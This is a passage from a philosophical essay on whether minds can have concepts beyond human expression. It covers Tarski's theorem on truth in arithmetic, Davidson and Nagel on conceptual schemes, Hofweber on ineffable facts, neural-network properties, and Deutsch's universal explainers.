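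The simplest rules are Tarski's equivalences for all arithmetical sentences, which let her go from "2 + 2 = 4" to "'2 + 2 = 4' is True" and back. She learns nothing new about numbers from them. Any proof has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many equivalences, say those for two sentences *A* and *B*. She could have read "*x* is True" throughout the proof as "either *x* is the code of *A*, and *A*; or *x* is the code of *B*, and *B*". That is an ordinary formula of arithmetic, and it makes both equivalences correct, so she could have proved the same facts about numbers without the word "True". The same holds if she may use "True" in induction.

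The result suits deflationists, who think that "true" is only a convenient device for endorsing sentences. *Conservativeness and translation-dependent T-schemes* (Ketland, 2000) describes these equivalences as the basic principle of many deflationist accounts. But they establish little about truth in general. Someone using them can prove of any particular sentence that either it or its negation is True but, as Tarski observed, can't prove that this holds for every sentence.

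Compositional rules remedy this. They follow the pattern of the definition in the richer language: "not *A*" is True just when *A* is not True, "*A* and *B*" is True just when both parts are, and so on for the other ways of building a sentence. Each rule covers infinitely many sentences. But if she may use induction only for properties she can state without "True", she still can't prove anything new about numbers. Krajewski, Kotlarski and Lachlan established this around 1981, and *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) describes two later proofs. She can also add that every arithmetical instance of induction is True. *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) lists this addition as conservative, meaning that it proves nothing new about numbers, although it can make some proofs enormously shorter.

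Her grasp of truth would have odd gaps. She could prove that "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0" is not True, and do the same with three false parts or a thousand, but she couldn't prove from the compositional rules alone that this holds for every length. The natural proof uses induction on the length, applied to a property that contains the word "True", and those rules don't include induction for such properties.

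Filling such gaps can, surprisingly, let her prove new things about numbers. Suppose she adds the principle that whenever a sentence "*A* or *B* or … or *Z*", of any finite length, is True, at least one of its parts is True. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło showed in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (2021) that she can then prove that the Peano axioms are consistent, which she could not do from the axioms alone. The reverse principle, that the long sentence is True if one of its parts is, lets her prove nothing new about numbers.

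With the compositional rules and unrestricted induction, she can prove this consistency directly. She first shows that the Peano axioms are all True and that each step of logic leads from True sentences to True ones. She then shows by induction that, for every number *n*, every proof with *n* steps or fewer has a True conclusion, so everything provable from the axioms is True. If the axioms led to a contradiction, every sentence would have a proof, including "0 = 1". But "0 = 1" is not True, so it has no proof, and the axioms are consistent.

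The coding makes this a fact about numbers, namely that no number is the code of a proof of "0 = 1". Gödel showed that nobody can prove it from the Peano axioms alone, if they are consistent. So a word with rules lets her prove an arithmetical sentence that she couldn't prove before. She doesn't need full induction for this. Leigh notes in *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) that a restricted form is enough, one in which "every" and "some" range only over numbers up to a limit.

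The proof assumes all the Peano axioms and more, so it would not reassure anyone who doubted them. It is more useful as evidence of how much the rules add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the rules are exactly as strong, for arithmetical purposes, as a theory of the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas can describe. She can treat "7 belongs to the set of primes" as "'*x* is prime' is True of 7", so the rules give her a substitute for the talk of sets that a definition of truth requires.

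### Whether the rules teach her what truth is

One could conclude that rules can supply a concept that no definition could. The woman has a word that applies to the right sentences, and she can use it in new cases and new proofs. She also seems to have learned what Fodor said nobody could, a concept that no combination of her old ones could express. His defenders could point to phrases in the old vocabulary equivalent to "prime" and "seven", but Tarski proved that there is no such phrase for this word.

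The philosopher Paul Horwich holds that the equivalences implicitly define truth, meaning that they fix what "true" applies to without giving another phrase for it. Ketland's *Beth's theorem and deflationism* (2009) accepts this in one sense, since only one class of sentences fits the equivalences if the number words have their usual meanings. In a stricter sense, rules implicitly define a new word only if they fix what it applies to however one interprets the old words. The logician Evert Beth proved that whenever rules do this, the old words also provide an ordinary definition of the new one. Truth has no such definition in arithmetic, so neither the equivalences nor the compositional rules implicitly define it in the stricter sense. The woman's rules therefore depend on her already understanding what numbers are.

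They may also depend on her already understanding what truth is. In her language, "True" is a property of numbers such as 90. She can use the rules to infer "0 = 0" from "90 is True", but she doesn't learn from them that 90 stands for a sentence or why anyone should care whether a sentence has this property. The logicians who wrote the rules knew both. Asay argues that Tarski's test relies on such knowledge, since we accept the test only because we see that it fits a notion of truth we already have. Horwich can reply that this notion is just our readiness to accept the equivalences.

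In *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, Davidson (1996) goes further than Asay. He counts truth among the most elementary concepts we have, and is inclined to say that we would have no concepts at all without it. In his view, Tarski used our concept of truth to describe particular languages and never said what his separate definitions have in common.

For a human learner, the view that she already has the notion of truth is more convincing. Anyone who can prove some sentences and reject others distinguishes, in practice, between getting something right and getting it wrong. But she may not yet be able to think about all arithmetical sentences at once, as she must to think that everything she can prove is true. The rules give her that ability. She is like Carey's children, who understand "two" and "three" before they understand "seven". If so, the rules extend a concept she partly had. Fodor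 could accept this and say that the concept was missing only from her language.

A clerk who followed the same rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols would gain much less. He could write out the consistency proof, and Lean could check it, but he would not know that it was about truth or numbers.

### Languages with their own word for truth

Nobody is in the woman's position, because people don't speak only arithmetic. English already contains the word "true", and speakers apply it to English sentences every day. Tarski said that the structure of everyday language isn't exact enough for the question of whether it is inconsistent to have a precise meaning. He said we can only guess that an exact language closely resembling it would be inconsistent.

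Tarski's hierarchy of languages is only one response to the liar. Simply discarding the equivalences that cause trouble doesn't work well, because there are countless ways to do it and some of them lead to false statements about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories that let "True" apply to sentences that contain "True". The Kripke–Feferman theory gives up the rule that "not *A*" is True just when *A* is not True, so the liar sentence and its negation are either both True or both not True. The Friedman–Sheard theory keeps the rule for "not" but weakens the rules for calling a sentence True when that sentence says another one is True. Strangely, in this theory one can prove that 0 has a certain property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, and also that some number lacks it. Other philosophers change the logic instead. All of these proposals have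 awkward consequences, but they show that a language can have a useful truth word for its own sentences.

Penrose used Gödel's results to argue that human mathematicians can do what no machine can, because they can see that a system of axioms is consistent when the system can't prove it. But a machine with the compositional rules for truth and full induction can also prove that the Peano axioms are consistent. To outdo every machine, a person would have to know that each machine's rules were consistent.

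Tarski's theorem limits what people can define within one exactly specified language, so it does not show that any concept lies beyond human minds. People got past this limit for arithmetic by defining arithmetical truth in terms of sets, and Tarski's work explains how to take the same step for the next language. If there is a concept that humans could never have, the reason must be something other than the lack of a definition in the language they currently use.

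## Whether there could be concepts humans can never express

The woman who speaks only the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for her language, but someone who can also talk about sets of numbers can. Perhaps all humans are in her position with respect to some other concept that only a different kind of mind could have. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the most extreme version of this idea, a whole language that humans could never translate, makes no sense.

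### An untranslatable language

Davidson was attacking conceptual relativism, the doctrine that different peoples or periods organise their experience with different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He pointed out that relativists explain their examples in familiar words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi, a Native American language, was too different from English for anyone to match up the two, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson accepted that languages differ in such ways. He wanted to know whether they could differ so much that translation failed altogether, and he argued roughly as follows:

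1. People who can translate each other's languages share a conceptual scheme. So a scheme is a set of languages that translate into one another, and a completely different scheme would be a language that we could not translate at all.
2. Such a language counts as a scheme, and not just as noise, because it either organises the world or fits the evidence of the senses.
3. A language that organises the world has to pick out the things in it, and then it is a language much like ours, which we could translate.
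4. A language that fits all the evidence there could ever be is one whose sentences are mostly true.
5. So a completely different scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
7. So we cannot make sense of a completely different scheme.

Davidson compares organising the world to organising a closet. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to leave them alone and organise the closet itself.

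Davidson bases his claim about truth and translation on Tarski's test for a definition of truth, which requires a translation of every foreign sentence. Nobody could therefore write any of Tarski's equivalences for a language that nobody could translate.

This is the doubtful claim. Anyone who defines truth for a foreign language in her own words has to translate it, but it doesn't follow that foreign sentences can be true only if she can translate them. If the woman who speaks only arithmetic reasoned like Davidson, she would conclude that no language contains truths she can't translate. She would be wrong, because Tarski's own theorem shows that no phrase in her language means "true sentence of arithmetic", and speakers of the richer language can use that phrase to state truths. Davidson could answer that the two languages have nearly everything else in common. He allowed that translation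 can fail locally, because the successful translations around a gap make the gap intelligible.

Davidson also considers an attempt to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnian speakers can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too remote from English for us to translate. This could happen if each translation is adequate but imperfect and the inaccuracies add up. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. The speaker might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly.

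We might wonder whether we had misunderstood the Saturnian, but we wouldn't have to conclude that we had. If our translations of Saturnian had worked for years, and he kept learning to build machines during his talks with Plutonians but couldn't explain the machines to us, the best explanation might be that the Plutonians had taught him something. That would be evidence of a language we couldn't translate, and we could have this evidence without translating any of the language.

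### When only some words fail to translate

Davidson then turns to languages that we can translate in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use "yawl" for both. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

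With a complete stranger, we would have to settle everything in this way at once, because we can't tell what he means without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson thinks we can begin only by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. When the stranger later rejects a sentence we accept, we can say he has a different belief or a different concept. Davidson holds that no evidence can force us to choose one description over the other, so we could never judge that somebody's concepts were radically different from ours. He adds that we can't say all people share one conceptual scheme either, because he has found no clear sense in which schemes could be the same or different.

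This is persuasive about yawls, but the evidence sometimes favors one interpretation. For instance, an examiner's game with counters can give good reason to say that the chess clerk lacks the concept of zugzwang and isn't just mistaken about it. Davidson's argument is therefore fairly good against the possibility of a completely alien scheme, but much weaker against the possibility of a few alien concepts in a language we can mostly translate.

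Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that Davidson refuted only one notion of a conceptual scheme, the one he took from Quine. On that notion, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and two schemes differ when their speakers disagree about which sentences are true. Wang thinks that a scheme shapes people's beliefs but doesn't consist of them, and that it determines which sentences can be true or false at all.

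Wang's example is a doctor of traditional Chinese medicine who says that an excess of yin in a person's spleen makes it painful. According to Wang, a Western doctor would not understand what he was asserting, so for her the sentence would be neither true nor false. If so, the test of being "largely true but not translatable" misses the difference between the two doctors, because she has no view on whether his sentences are true.

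Some Western doctors would say that the sentence is false because there is no such thing as yin. Wang's account is more convincing for a doctor who has never heard of the theory. But she could study it, and many people have learned both kinds of medicine. The example may defend conceptual relativism against Davidson, but it doesn't help show that some concepts are beyond all humans.

### People with a permanent mental age of nine

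The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He read Davidson as committed to the view that whatever exists must be "possibly conceivable by us", which seemed to him "crazily self-important" for creatures who are such a small part of the universe.

Nagel asks his readers to consider people who have the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives. There are mathematical truths that nobody could teach them to understand. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that no truths lay beyond their language, we would know that he was wrong. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and they might know that we are wrong if we draw the same conclusion.

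The nine-year-olds have general ideas, such as existence and truth, that apply to things they could never describe. Nagel thinks our own general ideas can likewise apply to things our specific ideas can't describe, which his opponents have to deny.

To assess the reply, we need to know who counts as "us" and what "possibly conceivable" means. Edward (2009) notes in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel doesn't define "us", and Edward takes it to include everyone whose mental faculties are neither dramatically better nor dramatically worse than Nagel's own. This boundary is vague, but people with a permanent mental age of nine are clearly outside it. Something is possibly conceivable by a person if she could become able to conceive of it. For example, someone who has never seen or heard of snow may be unable to conceive of snow falling, but she could become able to by seeing it. If she could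 conceive of something only after a dramatic improvement in her faculties, it doesn't count as possibly conceivable by us, because she would then no longer be one of us.

Edward complains that Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in things beyond our understanding, and never discusses Tarski's test, which was Davidson's reason for departing from that view. Nagel indeed doesn't discuss the test, but he may not need to. If the nine-year-olds can reach a false conclusion from Davidson's premises by the same steps, his argument must contain a mistake, even if Nagel can't say where it is.

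A better answer, which Edward offers on Davidson's behalf, is that their conclusion might be true. He imagines a child who can play chess and sees a player resign. The adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They show him on the board, but he can't follow, and tests suggest he never will. Yet he knows every word in the explanation, including "king", "move" and "checkmate". So his language can express a truth he can't understand.

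Davidson's claim was about what our language can express. He can therefore say that superior beings might know truths we could never grasp, and that these truths would still have English translations, although no human could follow them. On this view, if we take the nine-year-olds' language to be English, they are right that it can express every truth. They are wrong only if they also think they could understand every truth.

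In a later note, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says that the child can follow a justification for checkmate in two moves, but the one for four moves is too long for him. This makes the example less useful for studying concepts, because the child has all the concepts he needs and lacks only the ability to keep track of many steps.

The answer also works only where the smaller language has enough words to define the concept. Suppose the nine-year-olds lived by themselves and spoke a simpler language than English. If they had words for numbers, "divides" and "every", they could express facts about primes, because they could define "prime" in those words. But if they spoke only the language of arithmetic, they would have no phrase for "true sentence of arithmetic", however long a phrase they could follow. Nagel's reply succeeds for people in that position. It doesn't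 show that we are in a similar position, but Davidson needed to show that we couldn't be.

### Lacking a concept and being unable to state a fact

Nagel writes about things we can't conceive, and Davidson about sentences we can't translate. Facts that nobody can state also differ from facts that people can state but lack a particular concept for.

A chess player who had never thought of zugzwang could still report of any such position that Black must move and that every legal move makes Black's position worse. The concept would let him see what these positions have in common and look for more of them, but he could state each fact without it. A Roman who said that a jar contained water may likewise have stated the same fact as a chemist who says that it contains H₂O. Whether he did depends on how finely we distinguish facts. If the chemist's fact is also about hydrogen, the Roman couldn't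 have stated it.

People can also have every concept they need and still be unable to state a fact. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality*, Hofweber (2018) gives the example of the exact distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. He estimates that there are about 10²⁴ grains, and so about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Anyone could state any one of these distances, but nobody could live long enough to list them all.

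Hofweber sets such cases aside. He calls a fact completely ineffable for us if humans could neither think it nor say it even with unlimited time and memory. An ineffable fact differs from one we can't find out. Nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd on 18 February 1923, but it is easy to say that it was. Ineffable facts aren't paradoxical either, because we can talk about a fact without being able to state it. The philosopher Colin McGinn holds that some problems are permanently closed to human minds, though Hofweber finds it unclear whether McGinn means that people can't represent the answers or only that they can't understand them.

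If some facts are completely ineffable, humans presumably lack something needed to think them, such as a concept. But even if no facts are ineffable, there could be concepts that humans will never have, just as people could state facts about chess positions before they had the concept of zugzwang.

### Whether any facts are ineffable

Hofweber first makes the case that there are ineffable facts. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but it can't represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Likewise, there might be facts that other beings can represent and we can't. Our minds also evolved to deal with medium-sized objects that we had to eat or avoid, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. If they could, what humans can think would exactly match what is the case, and since these are quite different things, we would want an explanation for the match.

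The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because physicists have found ways to describe the very small, which Hofweber himself says is nothing like the world of medium-sized objects. The comparison with the bee has a similar weakness. People, unlike bees, define new terms and wonder what they are unable to represent, so they may differ from bees in kind as well as in degree. The demand for an explanation is harder to dismiss, because nobody has a good account of why humans should be able to represent every fact.

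Hofweber then asks what we might be missing. He imagines an alien who speaks our language perfectly and tries to tell us a fact that is ineffable for us. If we only lacked a name for some object, the alien could tell us the name, and we could use it as we use "Socrates" for a man none of us has met. The alien might also give us a predicate, such as "is wallereanesfsa". Hofweber says this might be enough for us to represent a property, even if we didn't understand what we were representing.

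If we allow this without restriction, stating any fact becomes too easy. The alien could name a whole fact "Fred", and we could announce that Fred is true. We would then be like the clerk who knows from a grandmaster that "Black is in zugzwang" is true, and Hofweber rightly calls such a victory shallow. He thinks the limit that matters is structural. Many sentences say that an object has a property, but "the road is wet because it rained" joins two whole sentences with "because". A creature that could only think of objects as having properties might be unable to think this, and we might lack other structures that we have no idea of. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, a dissertation that Hofweber helped supervise, argues that we shouldn't describe our limits in terms of ineffable facts or truths.

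Scientists never seem to run into an ineffable fact, which is strange if there are so many. Hofweber explains this by imagining creatures who know only the whole numbers, positive, negative and zero, and can only add, subtract and multiply them. Every calculation they tried would give another whole number, so they would naturally think there was no other kind. They would never come across ½, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two of their numbers. In the same way, people who look for the cause or explanation of something they can think about may find only other things they can think about.

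Hofweber nevertheless doubts that there are ineffable facts, because of how words like "something" work. If a man needs an assistant, it follows that he needs something, even if there is no particular assistant he needs. Hofweber thinks "he needs something" can be short for "he needs an assistant, or he needs a unicorn, or he needs a holiday", and so on for every suitable phrase in the speaker's language. A sentence with "everything" can likewise be short for a long sentence joined by "and".

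Hofweber suggests that statements about facts work like this too, since "that it is raining" specifies what somebody said without naming any object. If he is right, "we can state every fact" means that we can state that it is raining, that 7 is prime, and so on through all the sentences of our language. Each of these claims is true, so there would be no ineffable facts. He admits that this may look like a trick, and that this simple version doesn't yet cover sentences that depend on context, such as "it is pink". According to Eklund's 2025 review, Hofweber's later book *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* defends a form of idealism mainly by a linguistic argument.

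But people with a permanent mental age of nine could make the same argument. If they had their own simpler language, they could say in it that they can state every fact, and on Hofweber's account they would be right. We could say in English that there are facts they can't state, and we would also be right, because "facts" in English would cover everything English can express. Superior beings might say the same about us in their language. So even if Hofweber is right about how we use the word "everything", other minds could have concepts that humans can never have.

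### Borrowing a word from aliens

The Swedish philosopher Matti Eklund considers the possibility of unfamiliar structures in his 2024 book *Alien Structure*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines an explorer who meets aliens whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. The explorer teaches them our language, and they find it incredible that reality could contain what would make our sentences true. Eklund thinks such a language is possible because it would be a miracle if familiar languages were the only possible ones.

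Eklund's handout *Three Kinds of Alienness*, from the same year, defines one language as alien relative to another if it has kinds of resources the other lacks, such as categories of words or ways of combining them. By this definition, a language with "because" would be alien relative to one that could only say that objects have properties. The interesting question is whether a language could be alien relative to every human language.

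Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that no language could be alien in Eklund's sense. If we heard an angel use the word "flurg", we could introduce our own word, *F*, and declare that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had anticipated this and replied that we still wouldn't represent the thing the way the angels do. He compares the sentence "Socrates is wise", which displays an object and a property, with a single letter, "A", which is declared to mean the same but doesn't display them.

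Richardson answers that the letter could display them too. We could declare that the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. We could similarly declare that *F* has whatever structure makes "flurg" suitable for describing reality. He concedes that making such a declaration work may be impossible in practice, but he sees nothing that rules it out in principle.

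Even if it worked, we would be no better off than the clerk after someone tells him that the dotted circle means zugzwang. Richardson himself comes close to saying this. He distinguishes indirect understanding, which is knowing that an utterance has a certain meaning, from direct understanding, which is thinking the thought it expresses. He proposes that a language is alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that people don't use to understand their own languages. Humans might then be able to express whatever the angels express without being able to think it.

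It makes sense to distinguish expressing a concept from having it. Humans can name almost anything, including concepts they lack, so the claim that they can "express" every concept is easy to defend but establishes little. Whether they could have every concept depends on what human minds can learn, which no argument about translation or borrowed words settles.

### More properties than descriptions

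Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use mathematics to suggest that neural networks could contain distinctions that humans can't describe. At each stage of its calculation, a network has an internal state, which is a list of numbers. They count any set of these states as a property. One such set might be the states in which the network is processing information about Paris, and another would be a random collection of states.

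People describe things with finite strings of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. We can put all possible descriptions in one numbered list, shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if such a list can include all of it. The properties are not countable if there are infinitely many possible states, as there are when the numbers can have infinitely many decimal places.

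The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor found a way to prove this. His method starts with an endless series of different states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There is a property that each state has if the description with the same number doesn't apply to it, and lacks if that description does. Description 1 doesn't pick out this property, because it applies to state 1 exactly when state 1 lacks the property. The same reasoning applies to description 2 and state 2, and so on through the list. No description on the list picks out the property, so there are more properties than descriptions.

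The last paragraph described the property that no description on the list picks out, but it used a richer language, one that can express what the descriptions on the list apply to. Tarski's definition of truth also requires a richer language. Speakers of the richer language can describe this property, but Cantor's proof then gives another that they can't describe. However many languages people invent in succession, most properties will never have a description.

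Hofweber uses a similar argument for ineffable facts. There are more real numbers, the numbers with endless decimals, than sentences, and for each number there is the fact that it is a real number. But these facts contain only one concept, that of a real number, and we have it. All we lack is names for most of the numbers, and Hofweber had already said that a missing name isn't the kind of limit that matters.

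Most of the properties Pierucci and colleagues describe aren't missing concepts either. Having a concept includes being able to apply it to new cases, and nobody could do this with a random set of states, because there would be no rule to learn for which states belong to it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary ways of dividing up the possible states. They count a property as represented only if the network tracks it reliably and uses it, and they say that experiments have to show which properties a network represents.

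They also acknowledge that actual networks store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible states is finite and every property has a finite description. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. But anyone can describe any of these properties by writing a row of 1,024 ones and zeros, with a one for each state that has the property.

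The remaining gap is in the length of descriptions. In any fixed code of ones and zeros, there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions with 1,013 digits or fewer, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that short. For most properties, then, no description is much shorter than the whole row. With 300 units instead of ten, the row would have more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

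A network couldn't use most of these properties either, because its parameters and the rules for calculating with them are a finite description of everything it does. If it has an internal signal that switches on in certain states, we can describe the property as "the states in which this signal switches on" and attach the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this description would fill the 400,000 volumes of the full-sized Chinese room, but it would still be far shorter than a row with one digit for every state. The model therefore can't use properties that have no description shorter than such a row.

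The counting argument therefore doesn't separate machines from people. If we treat the activity of a brain as a list of numbers with endless decimals, brain states also have more properties than there are descriptions, and the same is true of the temperatures in a room with a thermostat. But that doesn't mean the thermostat has concepts beyond human understanding.

Pierucci and colleagues' distinction between designating a representation and interpreting it is more useful. Researchers could designate a signal in a network by its position and effects without being able to say what it represents. The 400,000 volumes would designate it too, but a person who read them all probably wouldn't acquire a concept, for the same reason that the man who works through them by hand doesn't learn Chinese. If a network uses a distinction whose shortest description is anywhere near that long, humans could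 write it down but may never be able to think with it.

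## Whether a mind that can run any program can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that can be explained, so no alien or machine could understand something that people in principle could not. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that a person with enough paper can run any program, and can therefore understand anything. The two arguments need separate answers, although Deutsch connects them.

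### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. A forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his answer. If our brains lack only speed or memory, he says, computers can supply both, much as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then Rees is just claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He adds that anyone who believes in a realm that only superhumans can explain would have had no reason to give up the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld brought winter.

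Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than a set of correct predictions. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that the testable predictions of a typical theory are "a tiny, tiny sliver" of what we learn from it about the world. People find explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch calls anything that can do this without limit a universal explainer, or a person, and he would count intelligent extraterrestrials and genuinely thinking machines as people. He thinks humans acquired this ability in one jump. He grants that there could be intermediate levels but knows of no plausible argument for them.

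Deutsch's reply to Rees works only if humans can explain whatever is explicable. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people explain things and chimpanzees don't, and that nothing can be more universal than a universal explainer. But Rees was doubting that people are universal explainers. Deutsch is right that believing in a particular realm beyond human understanding would be arbitrary, but it is much less arbitrary to think that some such realm may exist.

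### A very large notebook

A computer is universal, or Turing complete, if, with the right program, it can do any calculation that any other computer can do. It needs only a few basic operations, because it can read a description of another machine and imitate it one step at a time. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer says that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are similar. If we met billion-year-old aliens, he believes, we could come to understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

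Egan offers this as a suspicion. Made into an argument, it might go like this:

1. A person with enough paper and time can run any program.
2. Understanding something consists in running some program.
3. So a person with enough paper and time can do whatever any mind does when it understands something.
4. So a person with enough paper and time can understand anything that any mind can understand.

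Searle would reject the claim that understanding consists in running a program, but even someone who accepts it can reject the conclusion. Suppose the aliens write out the program of one of their own minds, and Egan works through it in his notebook while that mind thinks about something no human has thought of. He would see the same thing Searle's operator sees, marks and rules for changing them. If the program were the size of a large language model, each word would take him thousands of years. A participant in the forum discussion makes the same comparison, writing that if anything understands in such a case, it must be the person and the pencil together, just as a machine's processor isn't conscious even if the machine is.

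By the same argument, an Amiga can understand anything. This may be true in one sense, since if minds are programs, somebody could load the right one. But that wouldn't help a chess program already on the disk to understand any more than it did before. A reader commenting on Egan's interview mentions two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, which run on the same hardware, although Rybka's rating is about 400 points higher. By the usual formula, Rybka should score about ten points in every eleven games against Chessmaster. The computer can run either program, but this doesn't help Chessmaster find Rybka's moves. If a human mind is also a program, it may gain just as little from its brain's ability to run others.

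A person can also understand things without calculating them. Another forum participant says that with an endless notebook he could probably compute A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function, and still make no sense of the result. The function grows so fast that A(4,2) already has 19,729 digits, and a clerk following the rules for computing A(5,5) would not reach its last digit in the lifetime of the universe. Yet anyone can find that digit without computing the rest. The number is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) minus 3. Every such tower with at least three 2s is a power of 16, so it ends in 6, and A(5,5) ends in 3.

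### A theory that a child could calculate

The commenter who wrote about the pencil gives the example of a kindergarten child who can't follow an adult's explanation of what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child knows some arithmetic, and he could learn the rules of Boolean logic, which combine "true" and "false" and are enough to build a computer from. He could therefore perform every logical operation the theory involves, but he would have no idea why he was performing them or how they related to anything else. If he forgot part of the theory, he couldn't work it out again, and he might not notice that it was gone.

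The example shows that understanding a theory takes more than being able to carry out its steps. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people could come to understand anything, because children grow up. The commenter thinks he could have followed the explanation early in high school, with some extra effort. Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine never could, so it matters what growing up adds. Part of it is knowledge, which teachers can pass on, and part may be the ability to hold more in mind at once. Harald Striepe, another reader of Egan's interview, argues that grasping a complicated relationship takes enough working memory to model its parts together, which differs from carrying out steps one after another. A person can store the parts in a notebook but still has to put them together in his head.

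### Explanation and computation

Deutsch's defenders in the forum reply that the passages from his book are not about Turing completeness, and they are largely right. Deutsch told Naval in *The Deutsch Files I* that ChatGPT, which he was using with GPT-4, understood neither what people said to it nor its own replies. GPT-4 runs on universal computers, so he can't think that Turing completeness is enough for understanding. In his view, a chatbot lacks creativity, the ability to make a bold guess and learn from it when it fails. He said he would be wrong about this if chatbots proved the Riemann conjecture, a problem connected with prime numbers, and he expected them to prove nothing like it. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 reportedly include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If mathematicians confirm it, Deutsch will have to say that the model is creative, or that settling a famous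 conjecture takes less creativity than he thought.

But Deutsch does bring computation into his argument. Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls his work on a universal quantum computer a major and lasting contribution. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that aliens' computers could have more speed and memory than ours but no other advantage, and that people miss the universality of explanation because they miss the universality of computation. He also told Naval that explanatory universality "rests on Turing universality", which in his view rules out a superintelligence beyond our understanding. He said people could take any superintelligence's program down to basic operations "and then back up to the explanatory level".

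Any program can be broken down into basic operations, and this is uncontroversial. Understanding the program from those operations is much harder. A man with Levesque's pamphlet of disguised sums could do it with a hint or two, but the pamphlet is only a few pages long. The commenter with the pencil imagines a computer, built around a star, that simulates a person down to the smallest physical detail. He says he wouldn't understand it in the usual sense of the word, even if he had built it himself.

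Explanatory universality is also less well established than computational universality. Turing could prove that a universal machine is possible because he had defined exactly what a machine does and how one could imitate another. Deutsch says that creativity, knowledge and explanation are "fundamentally impossible to define", because a system that met the definition could never go beyond it. If he is right, nobody can prove that every explainer can reach every explanation. Universal computers are equivalent because they can imitate each other, but imitation doesn't help here, because a person could imitate an alien's reasoning step by step without understanding it, like the man in the Chinese room. Deutsch might not mind having no proof, since he thinks all knowledge is conjecture. Centuries of scientific success support his conjecture, but that record includes only problems that people were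 able to solve.

### Adding memory and speed to a person

Deutsch treats memory as minor. Early humans may have had less of it, or found complex sentences harder, but he told Naval that this was only "a factor of two or five in efficiency". A critic in the forum objects that a limit on the amount of memory can become a limit on the quality of thought, because a mind with limited memory can entertain only some theories. The critic adds that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. A defender replies that people can create as much memory as they need, whenever they need it.

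Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One commenter argues that this worked because the important points went back into Einstein's brain, where he could reason with them. A result too large to fit there would have stayed on the paper. The commenter then imagines engineers slowly adding hardware to his own brain until he thinks of it as part of his mind. He grants that this future self could come to understand anything, but he doubts that it could come back and explain what it knew to the person he is today.

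One may wonder whether it would still be him. Childhood is a reason to think so, since we consider a physicist the same person she was at five, even though she now understands things she couldn't then. But if gradual change is enough, the claim that people can understand anything means very little. Another reader of Egan's interview objected that by his reasoning earthworms should be able to understand us, because they have neurons too. The comparison is unfair to Egan, because an earthworm can't follow a rulebook, but it is a fair objection to anyone who relies on augmentation. If engineers added neurons to an earthworm one at a time until it could do physics, nobody would say that earthworms had been able to understand physics all along.

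Whether the engineers can give someone new understanding depends on what they add. Suppose they enable a woman to keep forty things in mind at once instead of four. She can now use the concepts she already had to follow arguments that used to be too long for her, and it is natural to say that she understands them. Suppose instead that they implant a device that runs an alien's mind and dictates its conclusions to her. She is then like Searle's man who has memorised the rulebook, and if anyone understands the alien's thoughts, it is someone other than her. If they erase her brain and load the alien's program into it, she will no longer exist, though there may be someone in her place who understands.

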